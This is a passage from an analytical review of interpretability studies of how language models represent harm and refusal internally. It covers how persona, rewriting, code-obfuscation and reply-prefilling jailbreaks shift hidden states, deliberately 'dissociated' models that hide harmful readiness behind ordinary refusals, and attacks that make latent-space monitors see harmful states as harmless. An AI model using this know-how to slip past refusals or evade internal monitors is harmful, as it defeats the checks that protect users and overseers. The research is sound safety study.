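The headline figure holds for Llama 2, which already refused most of these attacks, but not for Vicuna. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to Vicuna's weaker safety training, which they think makes its boundary less clear. The measure can also overcount refusals, because its list of stock phrases includes "As an". A reply that began "As an engineer" would count as a refusal.

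With the defence switched on, all the hidden states from every type of jailbreak in Vicuna 7B were inside the ball around the harmful prompts. If jailbreaks work by leaving that region, the model should then have refused nearly all of them. In a larger test on AdvBench, it refused more than 90% of the prompts from each of five attacks but only 20.8% of the automatically varied persona prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. Being inside the ball may mean little in any case, because a formula that pulls outlying values towards the average will tend to pull any prompt into it.

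Gao and colleagues treat the layers their search selected as further evidence that the low and middle layers matter most. But they started the search with layers 2 and 12 switched on, the same two layers they name for Llama 2. Searches from several starting points would be more convincing.

### Jailbroken requests as a third group

Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, provide better evidence that jailbroken requests form a group of their own. Adding an image to a harmful text request can make the model answer it. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, even a blank image raised the success rate of these requests on one dataset by 28%. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in LLaVA and two other models, with 7 and 19 billion parameters.

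Wei and colleagues left the harmful requests undisguised and compared harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. At the last token, the main direction of variation separated harmless from harmful requests, and the second separated refused from answered requests. This pattern could have been an artefact of the plot, so they trained linear probes on the full hidden states. The probes distinguished all three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers.

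A third group doesn't require a new kind of internal state. In the earlier example with one coordinate for harm and one for refusal, a harmless request that the model answers sits at $(0,0)$, a harmful request that it refuses at $(1,1)$, and a harmful request that it answers at $(1,0)$. Zhao and colleagues' cluster score would not reveal the third point as separate, because it measures only which of two centres a hidden state resembles more. At the last template token, an answered harmful request could be closer to the harmless centre than to the refused one and still be distinct from both.

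To measure what the image contributes, Wei and colleagues took the average hidden state of answered harmful requests, subtracted the average for refused ones, and scaled the result to length one. They then calculated how far adding an image $I$ to a text $T$ moves the hidden state along this jailbreak direction $d$:

$$s = \big[h(I,T)-h(T)\big]\cdot d$$

Adjusted for the total size of the shift, $s$ was larger for answered requests than for refused ones, and close to zero for harmless requests. The same direction worked on a second dataset and on several attacks that hadn't been used to define it. When the researchers covered the images with varying amounts of noise, images that showed more of the harmful content produced larger shifts and more harmful answers. Wei and colleagues report that subtracting this part of the shift also made the models safer.

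They conclude that the models recognise harm but fail to refuse. The jailbreak direction can't show that the models recognise harm, because both groups used to define it are harmful. The evidence for recognition is that answered harmful requests look different from harmless ones, and that many harmful answers contain warnings. But the difference could reflect topic unless the harmless requests match the harmful ones in subject. A model could also add a warning because of what it has just written.

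Earlier studies of vision-language models concluded the opposite, that images stop a model from detecting harm. Wei and colleagues point out that those studies mostly removed the harmful words from the text and put the harmful content in the image. It is unsurprising that the request looked more harmless without those words. Both conclusions could be right for the inputs each study tested.

### The same jailbreak at different depths

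Whether a model represents jailbreaks as closer to harmful or harmless prompts can depend on the layer. According to Gao and colleagues, *EEG-Defender* (2024) presents jailbreaks as starting near harmful prompts in the low layers and gradually moving towards harmless ones. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) report the opposite trend in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*. In their plots of Llama 2 7B, successful jailbreaks lay between the harmless and harmful groups at layer 5, moved towards the harmful group at layer 10 and lay among the harmful prompts at layer 15.

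The persona prompts and rewrites that He and colleagues tested on the same model showed a similar change, but code obfuscation and nested fiction did not. This change makes sense if early layers mostly represent individual words and later layers combine them into a meaning.

The plots are weak evidence on their own. Each one shows 150 successful jailbreaks, but Wagle and colleagues' main experiment produced only 4 successes from 30 attacks, and a later one produced 42 from 500. They don't explain where the rest of the 150 came from. Each plot's axes also depend on how the prompts vary at that layer, so a dot's change in position between plots can't be read as movement through a single space. Layer 15 is also only about halfway through a 32-layer model.

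Lin and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks of this model move towards the harmless centre. This need not conflict with the plots, because a request can move towards that centre without crossing the midpoint. In their final-layer figures, successful prompts with appended text were on average just on the harmful side of the midpoint, while successful rewrites were on the harmless side.

Most of Wagle and colleagues' study concerns attribution graphs, which are maps of how features inside a model influence one another. They approximated the MLP in each layer with a small network whose features are mostly inactive at any one time, then estimated how strongly feature $i$ affects feature $j$ as

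$$w_{ij} \approx \frac{\partial u_j}{\partial a_i}\,a_i$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ and $u_j$ is the input to feature $j$. The strength of a path is the product of the weights along it. For each of 30 attacks, they found the 20 strongest paths on a related harmless prompt and measured how much the attack changed them. They call this change "path rerouting".

It was the only one of four measures that correlated significantly with success ($r = 0.46$, $p = 0.01$). The graphs covered only layers 0 to 5. When the researchers included layers up to 15, the correlation fell to 0.21 and was no longer significant. They think it fell because their approximation was poor in several of the added layers. That explanation is plausible, but the result still depends on four successes and the earliest layers. Switching off the three most strongly activated new features did not restore refusal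 in any of the four.

Another measure, "safety suppression", showed no relationship with success, and Wagle and colleagues infer that jailbreaks bypass safety features without turning them off. The comparison can't support this because they counted features that were active on the harmless prompt and weaker on the attack. If an attack starts from a question about cooking, the weakened features are likely to concern cooking. Finding suppressed safety features would require comparing the jailbreak with a plain harmful request that the model refuses.

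### Three jailbreaks with different internal effects

Chua and colleagues compared three kinds of jailbreak, measuring harm at the last instruction token and refusal at the last template token. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harm and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and most distinct in layers 20 to 28. Ball and colleagues took their harmfulness vectors from a middle layer, so if their models resemble Llama 3.1, those vectors may have contained a good deal of refusal. Qwen2.5 7B had no such peak in similarity, however, and the cosine similarity between its two directions was only 0.05 to 0.17 across most layers.

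The table shows Chua and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B at layer 27, including the harm signal during the reply.

| Request | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Harm signal during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Present | Present | Strong |
| Persona framing | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Iterative rewriting by another model | Below zero | Present | Strong |
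| Code obfuscation | Near zero | Suppressed | Moderate |
| Harmless request | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Persona framing leaves the harm signal in place, which fits the view that only refusal fails, although the signal could be a response to the original wording. Code-obfuscated requests look harmless on both measures, as expected if jailbreaks disguise harm. Rewriting also removes the harm signal, and in most layers it makes the request look less harmful than an ordinary harmless one. Chua and colleagues suggest that the rewritten requests resemble educational or safety-minded questions, an explanation based as much on style as on harm.

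Chua and colleagues conclude that successful attacks suppress refusal before the reply, but their rewriting results don't fit this well. Successful rewrites activate the refusal direction and the model answers anyway, so a high reading on a refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal. The signal may have been too weak to cause one, or the direction may include something else that rewriting increases.

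The rewriting result may not extend to Qwen. The paper reports in one place that persona prompts and rewrites both have moderate to high harm and refusal signals in Qwen2.5 7B, but in another that rewriting lowers the harm signal below zero in both models. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, so the evidence for a clean division between the three jailbreaks comes mainly from Llama.

### Harm in the request or harm in the reply

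To read the hidden states while a model is replying, Chua and colleagues needed examples of harmful replies, which the models normally refuse to write. They removed the refusal direction to obtain such replies, then averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of harmful, refused and harmless replies. Before rescaling to length one, the two directions were

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad v_{\text{refusal}} = \bar h_{\text{refused}} - \bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

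The refusal direction comes from comparing two kinds of reply to harmful requests, which should remove most of the effect of the request's subject. The harm direction lacks this control because it comes from comparing replies on subjects like bombs with replies on ones like Roman history, so it probably partly reflects topic.

Chua and colleagues take the strong return of both signals in replies to persona prompts and rewrites as a sign that the model recognises the harm while writing. The return of the refusal signal may be less than it seems. If $\hat v$ denotes a direction after rescaling, the refusal reading of an average harmful reply, relative to a harmless one, is

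$$(\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}})\cdot \hat v_{\text{refusal}} = \lVert \bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}}\rVert\,\cos(v_{\text{harm}},v_{\text{refusal}})$$

At layer 27, that cosine was 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. Because the directions overlap, an ordinary harmful reply has a higher refusal reading than a harmless one, even though it belongs to the group that didn't refuse. Chua and colleagues also plotted each kind of request at the token where its signal was strongest, which makes the signals look larger than they would at a typical token. They plotted the harmless replies the same way and those readings stayed low, so the choice of token can't explain the whole difference.

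The returning harm signal could reflect either the request or the reply. Once a model has written part of a harmful answer, its hidden states can draw on the harmful words in that answer. The signal might then come from those words, as it could if someone else had written them, while the model's representation of the request stays the same. Or writing the answer might make the purpose of a disguised request clear.

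An experiment could separate these possibilities by placing the same two replies, one harmful and one harmless, after both a disguised harmful request and a harmless one, such as a request to check the text's spelling. If the signal changes only with the reply, it concerns the text. If it changes with the request while the text stays the same, the model is also using information about what the user asked for.

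A monitor could still use a signal about the text to raise an alarm before the answer is complete. But the signal would provide little evidence about whether the prompt-side boundary had tracked harm, and an ordinary text classifier reading the partial reply might work as well.

### Training the two signals to rise together

Chua and colleagues used their findings to train models to refuse whenever either signal appears. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last instruction token and the harm direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the corresponding value for refusal at the last template token. On a harmful request, the training penalty is

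$$L = \max(0,\,0.5-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,0.5-p_{\text{ref}})$$

A persona prompt with a harm value of 0.6 and a refusal value of −0.1 would have a penalty of $0+0.6$, so training would raise only its refusal signal. On harmless requests, the penalty applies to any positive value. The method, called HARC, applies the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply. Two other terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

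Each signal has its own penalty in this formula, so no term directly links the two. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the link develops only indirectly, as training raises both signals on the same requests and they periodically recalculate the directions. The harm and refusal directions still became much more similar in the trained layers, and persona prompts and rewrites moved among the plain harmful requests.

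Average attack success fell 4.67-fold in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.430 to 0.092, and 4.75-fold in Qwen2.5 7B. A language model graded each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and Chua and colleagues converted the average grade to a scale from 0 to 1, so these figures are not the share of attacks that succeeded. The attacks were iterative rewriting, persuasive rewriting, nested fiction and code obfuscation. They did not include the persona prompts from the internal analysis.

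In Llama, the score for code obfuscation fell only from 0.350 to 0.290, while the scores for the other three attacks fell to 0.06 or below. The hidden states of the obfuscated requests stayed among those of harmless requests. Chua and colleagues say this is because training can strengthen a harm signal but can't create one where the model has hardly any. The method worked better against code obfuscation in Llama 3.1 70B, where the score fell from 0.688 to 0.242.

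Only part of the improvement comes from linking the signals. In a comparison that left out nested fiction, training with only the two ordinary terms lowered Llama's average score from 0.492 to 0.233, and adding the harm and refusal penalties lowered it to 0.120. About 70% of Llama's improvement therefore required no link between the signals, as did about half of Qwen's. In Llama, applying the penalties only to the prompt or only to the reply worked about as well as applying them to both, so the results don't show that a model needs the reply-side signal to resist these attacks.

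The effect on harmless requests is better evidence that the harm direction contains useful information. Llama refused 10.9% of the safe XSTest prompts before training, 6.5% after training with the ordinary terms and 3.5% with the full method. If the method had only made the model more inclined to refuse, that rate would have risen.

The table sets the main measurements of jailbreaks side by side.

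| Study | Models | Token position | Layers | Prompts compared | Verdict on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Small Llama, Vicuna and Gemma chat models | Last token | Final | Harmful and harmless prompts of similar format and length | Successful ones are closer to harmless prompts than failed ones in Llama, but not reliably elsewhere |
| Ball and colleagues | Seven chat models, 3–14B | End of the instruction | Middle | Harmful requests and harmless versions with similar wording | They lower a harmfulness signal that may include refusal |
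| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B | End of the instruction and last template token | Average over all | Refused harmful and accepted harmless requests | Some suppress only refusal, while persuasive rewriting can also lower harm |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Four chat models, 7–14B | Request, then start of the reply | Later | Harmful requests and harmless versions on the same topic | Under persona framing, the difference survives at the request and mostly disappears before the reply |
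| Gao and colleagues | Vicuna 7B | Last token | All, with the largest shifts in low and middle layers | AdvBench and other harmful collections against Alpaca | They leave the harmful region without fully joining the harmless one |
| Wei and colleagues | Three vision-language models, 7–19B | Last token | Middle and deep | Harmless, refused harmful and answered harmful requests with images | They form a separate group |
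| Wagle and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Not stated for the plots | 5, 10 and 15 | Harmful and harmless requests | They look partly harmless early and harmful by the middle layers |
| Chua and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | End of the instruction, last template token and first 32 reply tokens | Mainly late | AdvBench against UltraChat, and harmful, refused and harmless replies | The effect depends on the jailbreak, and a harm signal appears during the reply |

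## Whether the model uses the boundary when it judges harm

The measurements in the table above show where hidden states lie relative to a boundary, but a model could produce that arrangement without using it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes reliably recovered a linguistic property even from models that could not use it for their task. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes testing whether a model uses a property by removing it from the hidden states and seeing whether the model gets worse at its task.

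### Three criteria for a representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three criteria for when a pattern of hidden states represents a property. The states must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible for a state to misrepresent the property. Harding takes these criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and treats them as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition.

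Hidden states carry information about a property if knowing the state $h$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Z$:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

Here $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty before seeing the state, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. A probe's average loss can't fall below $H(Z \mid h)$, so $H(Z)$ minus that loss is a lower bound on the information the states carry about $Z$.

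Harm boundaries easily meet this criterion, but a boundary that follows only the style of a dataset's harmful requests can meet it too.

To test whether a model uses the information a hidden state contains about a property, Harding proposes removing that information and leaving the rest of the state unchanged. If the model was using the information, it should then perform worse. This is hard to do for harm because nobody knows exactly how later layers read the information. Removing what one probe detects may leave plenty behind, as it did in Shah and colleagues' experiment. Harding therefore proposes reducing the information available to every successful probe that could plausibly read it the way later layers do.

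Leaving the rest of the state unchanged is just as difficult, because one vector carries information about many properties. So neither removing the refusal direction nor Ball and colleagues' residual-vector control shows which property the model was using.

Whether a model uses a boundary can also depend on the task. It might use the boundary when deciding whether to refuse a request but not when answering a question about harm, or the reverse.

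On Harding's account, a hidden state that misrepresents a request leads later layers to process the request as though it had a property it lacks. A probe's mistake doesn't show that this has happened. Suppose a harmful request, obfuscated as code, falls on the harmless side of a probe's boundary. The hidden state misrepresents the request if the model then treats it as harmless, but if the model still calls it harmful when asked, the probe may be wrong. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests testing this by shifting the state towards the correct label and seeing whether the model's performance improves.

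Philosophers disagree about whether this criterion is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own purposes. The criterion is still useful for studying jailbreaks because it distinguishes the model's mistakes from those of the researchers' classifier.

### Opposite words for judging harm and refusing

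When ordinary steering makes a model refuse a request, the refusal doesn't show whether the model judges the request more harmful or is just more inclined to refuse. Zhao and colleagues designed a "reply inversion task" in which these two effects lead the model to give opposite answers.

The test presents an instruction, such as one about how to kill the lights in a room, as something a user wants, and asks the model whether it could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. For a harmless instruction, the correct answer is "No", a word associated with refusal. Making the model judge the instruction as harmful should change the answer to "Certainly", while making it more inclined to refuse should keep the answer at "No".

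The table shows what happened when Zhao and colleagues steered along the two directions.

| Instruction | Correct answer | Steering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Add the harm direction | Answers change to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | Add the refusal direction | Answers mostly stay at "No" |
| Harmless | No | Subtract the refusal direction | Answers tend towards "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract the harm direction | Answers change to "No" |
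| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract the refusal direction | Answers do not change to "No" |

Zhao and colleagues report this pattern in Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their main results are plots of the share of "No" answers at each layer. They used several versions of the question and a different one for Llama 3, because small models sometimes responded to the original instruction instead of the question.

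The comparison between the two directions is flawed because Zhao and colleagues added the harm direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token of the prompt, including the closing template. A vector added at the last token can influence the next word directly, so position could explain some of the difference. They did this because, in Qwen2, the refusal direction had almost no effect when added only to the instruction. That result is useful evidence, since the harm direction did change the model's answers when added at the same position.

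They also computed harmful-minus-harmless directions at neighbouring tokens and added each one before the question. The direction from the last token of the instruction changed the answers most in both models. This supports their choice of that token and makes it unlikely that an arbitrary difference between the two datasets would work as well.

So the models can use information along the harm direction when they answer a question about harm, but that information may still concern the subject of the request rather than its harmfulness. In a variation of the experiment on Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues tried to make the model answer "No" about requests involving hate, harassment and violence. Subtracting the harm direction for that category produced up to 100% "No" answers at the best layer, and so did subtracting the direction for adult content. The direction for political campaigning produced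 only 32%, and the average direction across all categories 52%.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that harm directions may be specific to each category, but the vectors could again represent subject matter instead of harm. If subtracting a vector removed the hateful content from a request, "No" would be a reasonable answer about what remains.

Steering can also push hidden states to places that ordinary prompts never reach. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) requires that an intervention's effects not be explainable as a mere disturbance of this kind. The harm vector is the difference between two averages, so adding it to harmless requests moves their average at the last instruction token exactly onto the harmful one:

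$$\mu_{\text{harmless}} + (\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}) = \mu_{\text{harmful}}$$

That makes the intervention less extreme than it might have been. However, Zhao and colleagues added the same vector to the earlier tokens, where the natural difference could be quite unlike that vector. Even at the last token, a steered request about the lights keeps most of its own features and gains the average features of harmful requests, a combination that perhaps no real prompt produces.

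A stricter version could replace the hidden state of a harmful request with one from a closely matched harmless request, so that the replacement is at least a state the model produces naturally. Researchers could also ask the model whether jailbroken requests are harmful. If it complies with a disguised request but calls it harmful when asked, and removing the harm signal changes only its answer to that question, then the signal affects the model's judgement of harm but does not control whether it refuses.

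### A readable signal that makes a poor lever

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studies a case where a harm signal is easy to read but hard to use for restoring refusal. The attack supplies the opening of the model's reply, which makes the model likely to continue with a harmful answer. The attack lowered refusal of AdvBench requests from 100% to 3% in Qwen2.5 1.5B, a much smaller model than most of those in earlier sections.

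A probe trained on the last token of the prompt flagged 100% of the attacked requests and none of the harmless Alpaca instructions. As Kwon acknowledges, this is less impressive than it sounds, because the attack comes after the prompt and can't alter the hidden state that the probe reads. The perfect score therefore measures how well the probe separates AdvBench from Alpaca. The probe also flagged 12% of the safe XSTest prompts, which only sound harmful.

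Kwon then tried to restore refusal by adding the harm direction throughout the prompt and reply. At the best setting, the model refused 83% of the attacked harmful requests, but it also refused 40% of the benign ones.

Good readings and poor control are compatible because they depend on different things. If a probe has weights $w$, adding a vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ changes its score by $\alpha(w \cdot v)$. The effect on refusal depends on how later layers respond. For a small change, it is approximately

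$$\alpha\,(g \cdot v)$$

where $g$ is the direction in which a change to the hidden state increases refusal most. Training a probe finds a useful $w$, but gives no guarantee that $g$ points the same way. A signal could also affect refusal at one token and have no effect at another.

A vector that strongly increases refusal may still not do so selectively. Suppose the model refuses whenever an internal refusal score is above zero, steering raises this score equally for every request, and the scores of harmful and benign requests each have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the steered model refused 83% of harmful requests and 40% of benign ones, the two average scores would be only about 1.2 apart. Ranking requests by this score would give an AUROC of about 0.80, compared with 0.996 for the probe. Steering would then be unselective because the attacked model's refusal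 score separates harmful from benign requests much less well than the probe does.

The effect depended heavily on where the harm direction was added. In a separate comparison at a fixed layer and strength, adding it everywhere restored refusal of 58% of harmful requests but also caused refusal of 40% of benign ones. Adding it only to the reply lowered these rates to 48% and 12%. Kwon suggests that adding it everywhere makes the benign prompt itself register as harmful. Increasing the strength at the reply raised the rates to 74% and 28%, and an even greater strength broke the model's output.

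A different vector worked better. Kwon averaged the model's hidden states from early in its refusals, then subtracted the average from the same part of its replies when the attack made it comply. Adding the difference restored refusal on 74% of harmful requests that Kwon had not used to compute it, while a random vector of the same length restored none. In another run, the refusal rate on benign requests rose only from 12% to 18%.

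Kwon attributes this success to transferring a full multidimensional state instead of a single direction, but the difference between two averages is also a single vector. A simpler explanation is that this vector came from comparing refusal with compliance at the point in the reply where it had to take effect, while the harm direction came from comparing two kinds of prompt.

The harm signal may still play a part in refusal. When Kwon weakened the attack so that the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests, the probe's score predicted its refusals with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer. The sample is small, and the requests also differed in topic and severity. At full strength, the attack seems to outweigh any influence the signal has. Much of the attack's effect comes from language models' general tendency to continue the text they are given. When Kwon stopped the early reply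 from attending to the supplied opening, harmful content fell from 64% to 25% even in the base model, which had no safety training. Cutting the same amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%.

Kwon also withdrew an earlier conclusion that refusal relies on a separate feature from harm. The conclusion was based on a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction on XSTest, where many refusals were reactions to alarming words in harmless prompts. In a later comparison, Qwen refused every AdvBench request, with or without such words. SmolLM2 1.7B, which refuses less readily, refused 66% of requests with them and 59% of those without. Harm, or something else that AdvBench requests share, influenced refusal more than the keywords did. The similarly low figure that Zhao and colleagues found in Llama 2 also calls for caution, since the prompts used to compute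 two directions can make them differ.

### Models trained to separate refusal from hidden states

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, deliberately separated a model's ordinary refusals from the hidden states behind them. They trained an openly harmful version and a "dissociated" version of each of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B. The dissociated version refuses harmful requests in ordinary use but answers them after a small, fixed change to its hidden states. Training also moved its middle-layer hidden states towards those of the harmful version.

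Behavioural tests did not reveal the change. The dissociated models refused direct harmful requests at least as often as the originals, and their rates of answering and refusing benign requests changed by at most 4 percentage points. Jailbreaks succeeded more often on the dissociated Llama but less often on the dissociated Gemma. A fixed probe of the replies also scored the original and dissociated models almost identically. That probe had learned to distinguish refusals from compliant replies, so the similar scores mainly confirm that both models were refusing.

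The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that led to harmful answers. In the last row, the original model receives hidden states from either itself or the dissociated version and then writes the reply.

| Test | Gemma original | Gemma dissociated | Llama original | Llama dissociated | Qwen original | Qwen dissociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 13 | 5 |
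| Small push along the harmful model's direction | 0 | 96 | 8 | 83 | 17 | 88 |
| Hidden states transferred into the original model | 0 | 17 | 2 | 55 | 13 | 43 |

The second row partly reflects what the researchers trained the models to do. But the dissociated models were also more vulnerable to changes found without knowledge of the trained direction. Those changes produced harmful answers to 54–86% of requests in the dissociated models and 3–48% in the originals. Random changes of the same size produced harmful answers to at most 12%.

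At the last token of the prompt, the dissociated models' hidden states were close to those of the harmful versions through the middle layers and moved back towards those of the original models only near the output. Jiang and colleagues describe this as harmful structure that the model's ordinary replies conceal. Their axis compares how a harmful model and the original respond internally to the same harmful requests, so a position near the harmful end more likely reflects readiness to comply than a representation of the requests as more harmful. The position is also partly a direct result of the training.

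The transfer experiment is more informative about use. The same middle-layer states lead to refusal when the dissociated model's later layers process them, but often to compliance when the original model's layers do. A hidden state's effect depends on the layers that process it, which is why Harding defines use in terms of how the rest of the system decodes the information. A state's position relative to a middle-layer boundary is therefore not enough to predict whether the model will refuse.

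These are constructed examples, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training produces such models. They applied their tests to four released models with safety training and found no large gap of this kind. Qwen2.5 7B showed the clearest sign of one, giving harmful answers to 16 of 60 requests after a small push, compared with 8 after a random one.

### A separation score and a failed defence

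Larger surveys often compare separation with safety scores without intervening on the models. In *DeepSight*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the distance between the average hidden states of safe and harmful examples. Mistral Small 24B had a separation score of only 1.89 and did badly on Flames, a safety benchmark. They conclude that poor separation "directly contributes" to failures of defence because the model can't reliably distinguish malicious requests from benign ones.

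The score doesn't even establish that the two groups overlap, because it ignores how widely each group scatters. If two averages are 1.89 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.2 along the line between them, a boundary halfway between the averages would sort nearly every request correctly. If the distance and the standard deviations were all 3,000, the same kind of boundary would be only about 69% accurate. Raw distances are especially hard to compare between models because their hidden states differ in length.

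Zhang and colleagues also report a separation score of 2,998.57 for Gemma 3 27B. They attribute the model's weak results on SALAD-Bench, another safety benchmark, and on MedHallu, a medical one, to this score being too high. There may be an ideal score between the two extremes, but two models chosen after the results were known can't establish that. If both low and high scores can cause failure, almost any poor result would fit the explanation.

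Even a reliable correlation would have other explanations. Mistral and Gemma differ in architecture, training data and safety training. Weak safety training could reduce both the separation and the refusal rate, without the first causing the second. Good separation is also not enough to protect a model. In Kwon's experiment, Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 97% of attacked requests despite almost perfect separation.

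To test for a causal effect, researchers would need to change the separation within one model while keeping the rest of its training the same, then measure refusal on new attacks. Chua and colleagues came closer to this by comparing training with and without their penalties, but the penalties strengthened both the harm and refusal signals, so the improvement can't be attributed to better separation of harm alone.

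## What evasion of internal monitors shows about the concept of harm

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attacks aimed at latent-space monitors can make a model behave harmfully while its hidden states look harmless to the monitor. This makes such monitors risky to rely on, but it is less clear what it means for the model's internal boundary between safe and harmful requests. The monitor may never have detected harm, or it may have detected harm imperfectly and the attacker exploited the gaps.

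### The argument from fragility

It is tempting to conclude that a boundary that fails like this never tracked harm. The argument has three steps:

1. An attack can move a request across the boundary without making the request any less harmful.
2. If the boundary tracked harm, a request would cross it only when its harm changed.
3. So the boundary doesn't track harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is too strict. A smoke alarm with a plastic bag tied over it won't go off when someone burns toast, yet it still responds to smoke that reaches it. People overlook a moth that matches the bark it rests on, but this doesn't show that human vision can't represent moths. On Harding's criteria, a state counts as a representation only if it can misrepresent something.

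A weaker premise is more reasonable. If the boundary tracks harm, a request should cross it only when something relevant to whether the request is harmful changes. Suppose a human moderator lets through a question about picking locks because the sender claims to be a locksmith's apprentice. The moderator may be wrong, but the story, if true, would make the answer less dangerous. If the moderator instead lets the question through because the sender added a row of random characters, the moderator probably wasn't judging harm.

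So how a monitor is evaded matters more than whether it can be evaded. Persuasive rewriting is closer to the locksmith's story, so evasion by rewriting is only weak evidence that the boundary tracks something other than harm. Evasion by appending near-nonsense text is stronger evidence, because that text is closer to the random characters.

The number of attempts matters too. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of getting past a monitor, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

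$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If an attacker makes 5,000 attempts, a monitor that fails once in 1,000 attempts has about a 99% chance of failing at least once, and a monitor that fails once in 20 is almost certain to fail. One successful attack therefore hardly distinguishes the two monitors, although the second fails 50 times as often.

The first premise is true of harm in the world but may be false of the model's judgement. The damage that instructions for a poison could do doesn't depend on the text around the request. If the attack misleads the model, however, a boundary that follows the model's judgement should put the request on the harmless side.

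Asking the model whether the request could hurt anyone, while the attack is still in place, would again help to separate the probe's mistakes from the model's. If the model answers no, the argument from fragility doesn't count against the judgement account. The test is imperfect because the attack could distort this answer too.

### When one way of reading fails

Even a sound argument against one boundary wouldn't show that the model has no concept of harm. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a case where one way of reading hidden states fails and another succeeds. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, most of which are zero. Researchers hope these features match concepts people recognise.

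In the study, small changes to a text greatly changed which sparse autoencoder features were active. Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap between the features active before and after the change by roughly 30%. Linear probes that had identified a concept in the original texts with at least 90% accuracy did about as well on 600 altered texts per probe. The concept could still be read from the model's activations, though the sparse features no longer showed it reliably. The comparison favours the probes, however, because the researchers designed their attacks to disturb the autoencoders.

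Probes also seem able to detect harm along more than one direction in a model's activations. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) reports that new probes still worked in Qwen2 7B after the original probes' directions were removed, as Shah, Angeline and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. A second probe might therefore detect a request hidden from the first. However, the directions the new probes use don't necessarily represent harm, because topic and style could also be detectable along many directions.

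### What a model needs to write a harmful answer

A defender of monitors can go further and argue that some information must survive any attack. A model can't write working instructions for a weapon without information about the weapon, and its words come from its hidden states. Let $y$ be the text of a reply, $h$ all the hidden states the model computes while writing and reading it back, and $Z$ the label that says whether the reply is harmful. Each word the model writes becomes input for the next step, so the hidden states together identify the text, and

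$$I(Z;h) \ge I(Z;y)$$

If a careful reader can tell from the text that a reply is harmful, the hidden states contain enough information to tell as well.

The inequality doesn't imply that this information is easy to find, and a linear probe at one layer could miss it completely. It also doesn't imply that the information amounts to a judgement of harm. A cookery writer might copy out a recipe for a poisonous mushroom, believing it to be edible. The writer would know the whole recipe, including the mushroom's name and how long to fry it, but not that it will kill someone. A model could likewise represent the chemicals and steps in a dangerous procedure without representing the danger.

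A monitor may need only information about the topic. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) substantially reduced attack success using probes that read hidden states throughout the reply. The paper attributes much of the probes' robustness to this continuous monitoring of states associated with harmful processes, but acknowledges that the attackers in its tests didn't know about the probes or target them.

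Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, proposed a similar probe that reads the first few tokens of the reply. In a correction included in the paper's second version, Mitra reports that errors in the evaluation code leave the experimental results unsupported, so the detection rates are not evidence for or against such probes. The correction doesn't affect the paper's theoretical argument that a defence comparing the hidden state at one layer with a benign reference can't catch an attack whose hidden state falls inside that reference. This is true almost by definition, and it would also apply to a detector that tracks harm very well. The argument doesn't show how often harmful behaviour produces such states.

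### Predictive patterns that break easily

Fragility could also mean that the boundary follows something real other than harm. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made a similar argument about image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. These classifiers can mislabel a picture after a change too small for people to notice. Ilyas and colleagues traced such mistakes to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the label well but are brittle and make no sense to people. Earlier explanations had treated the mistakes as bugs in the classifiers.

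With a label $y$ of 1 or −1 and a feature $f$, the idea is that

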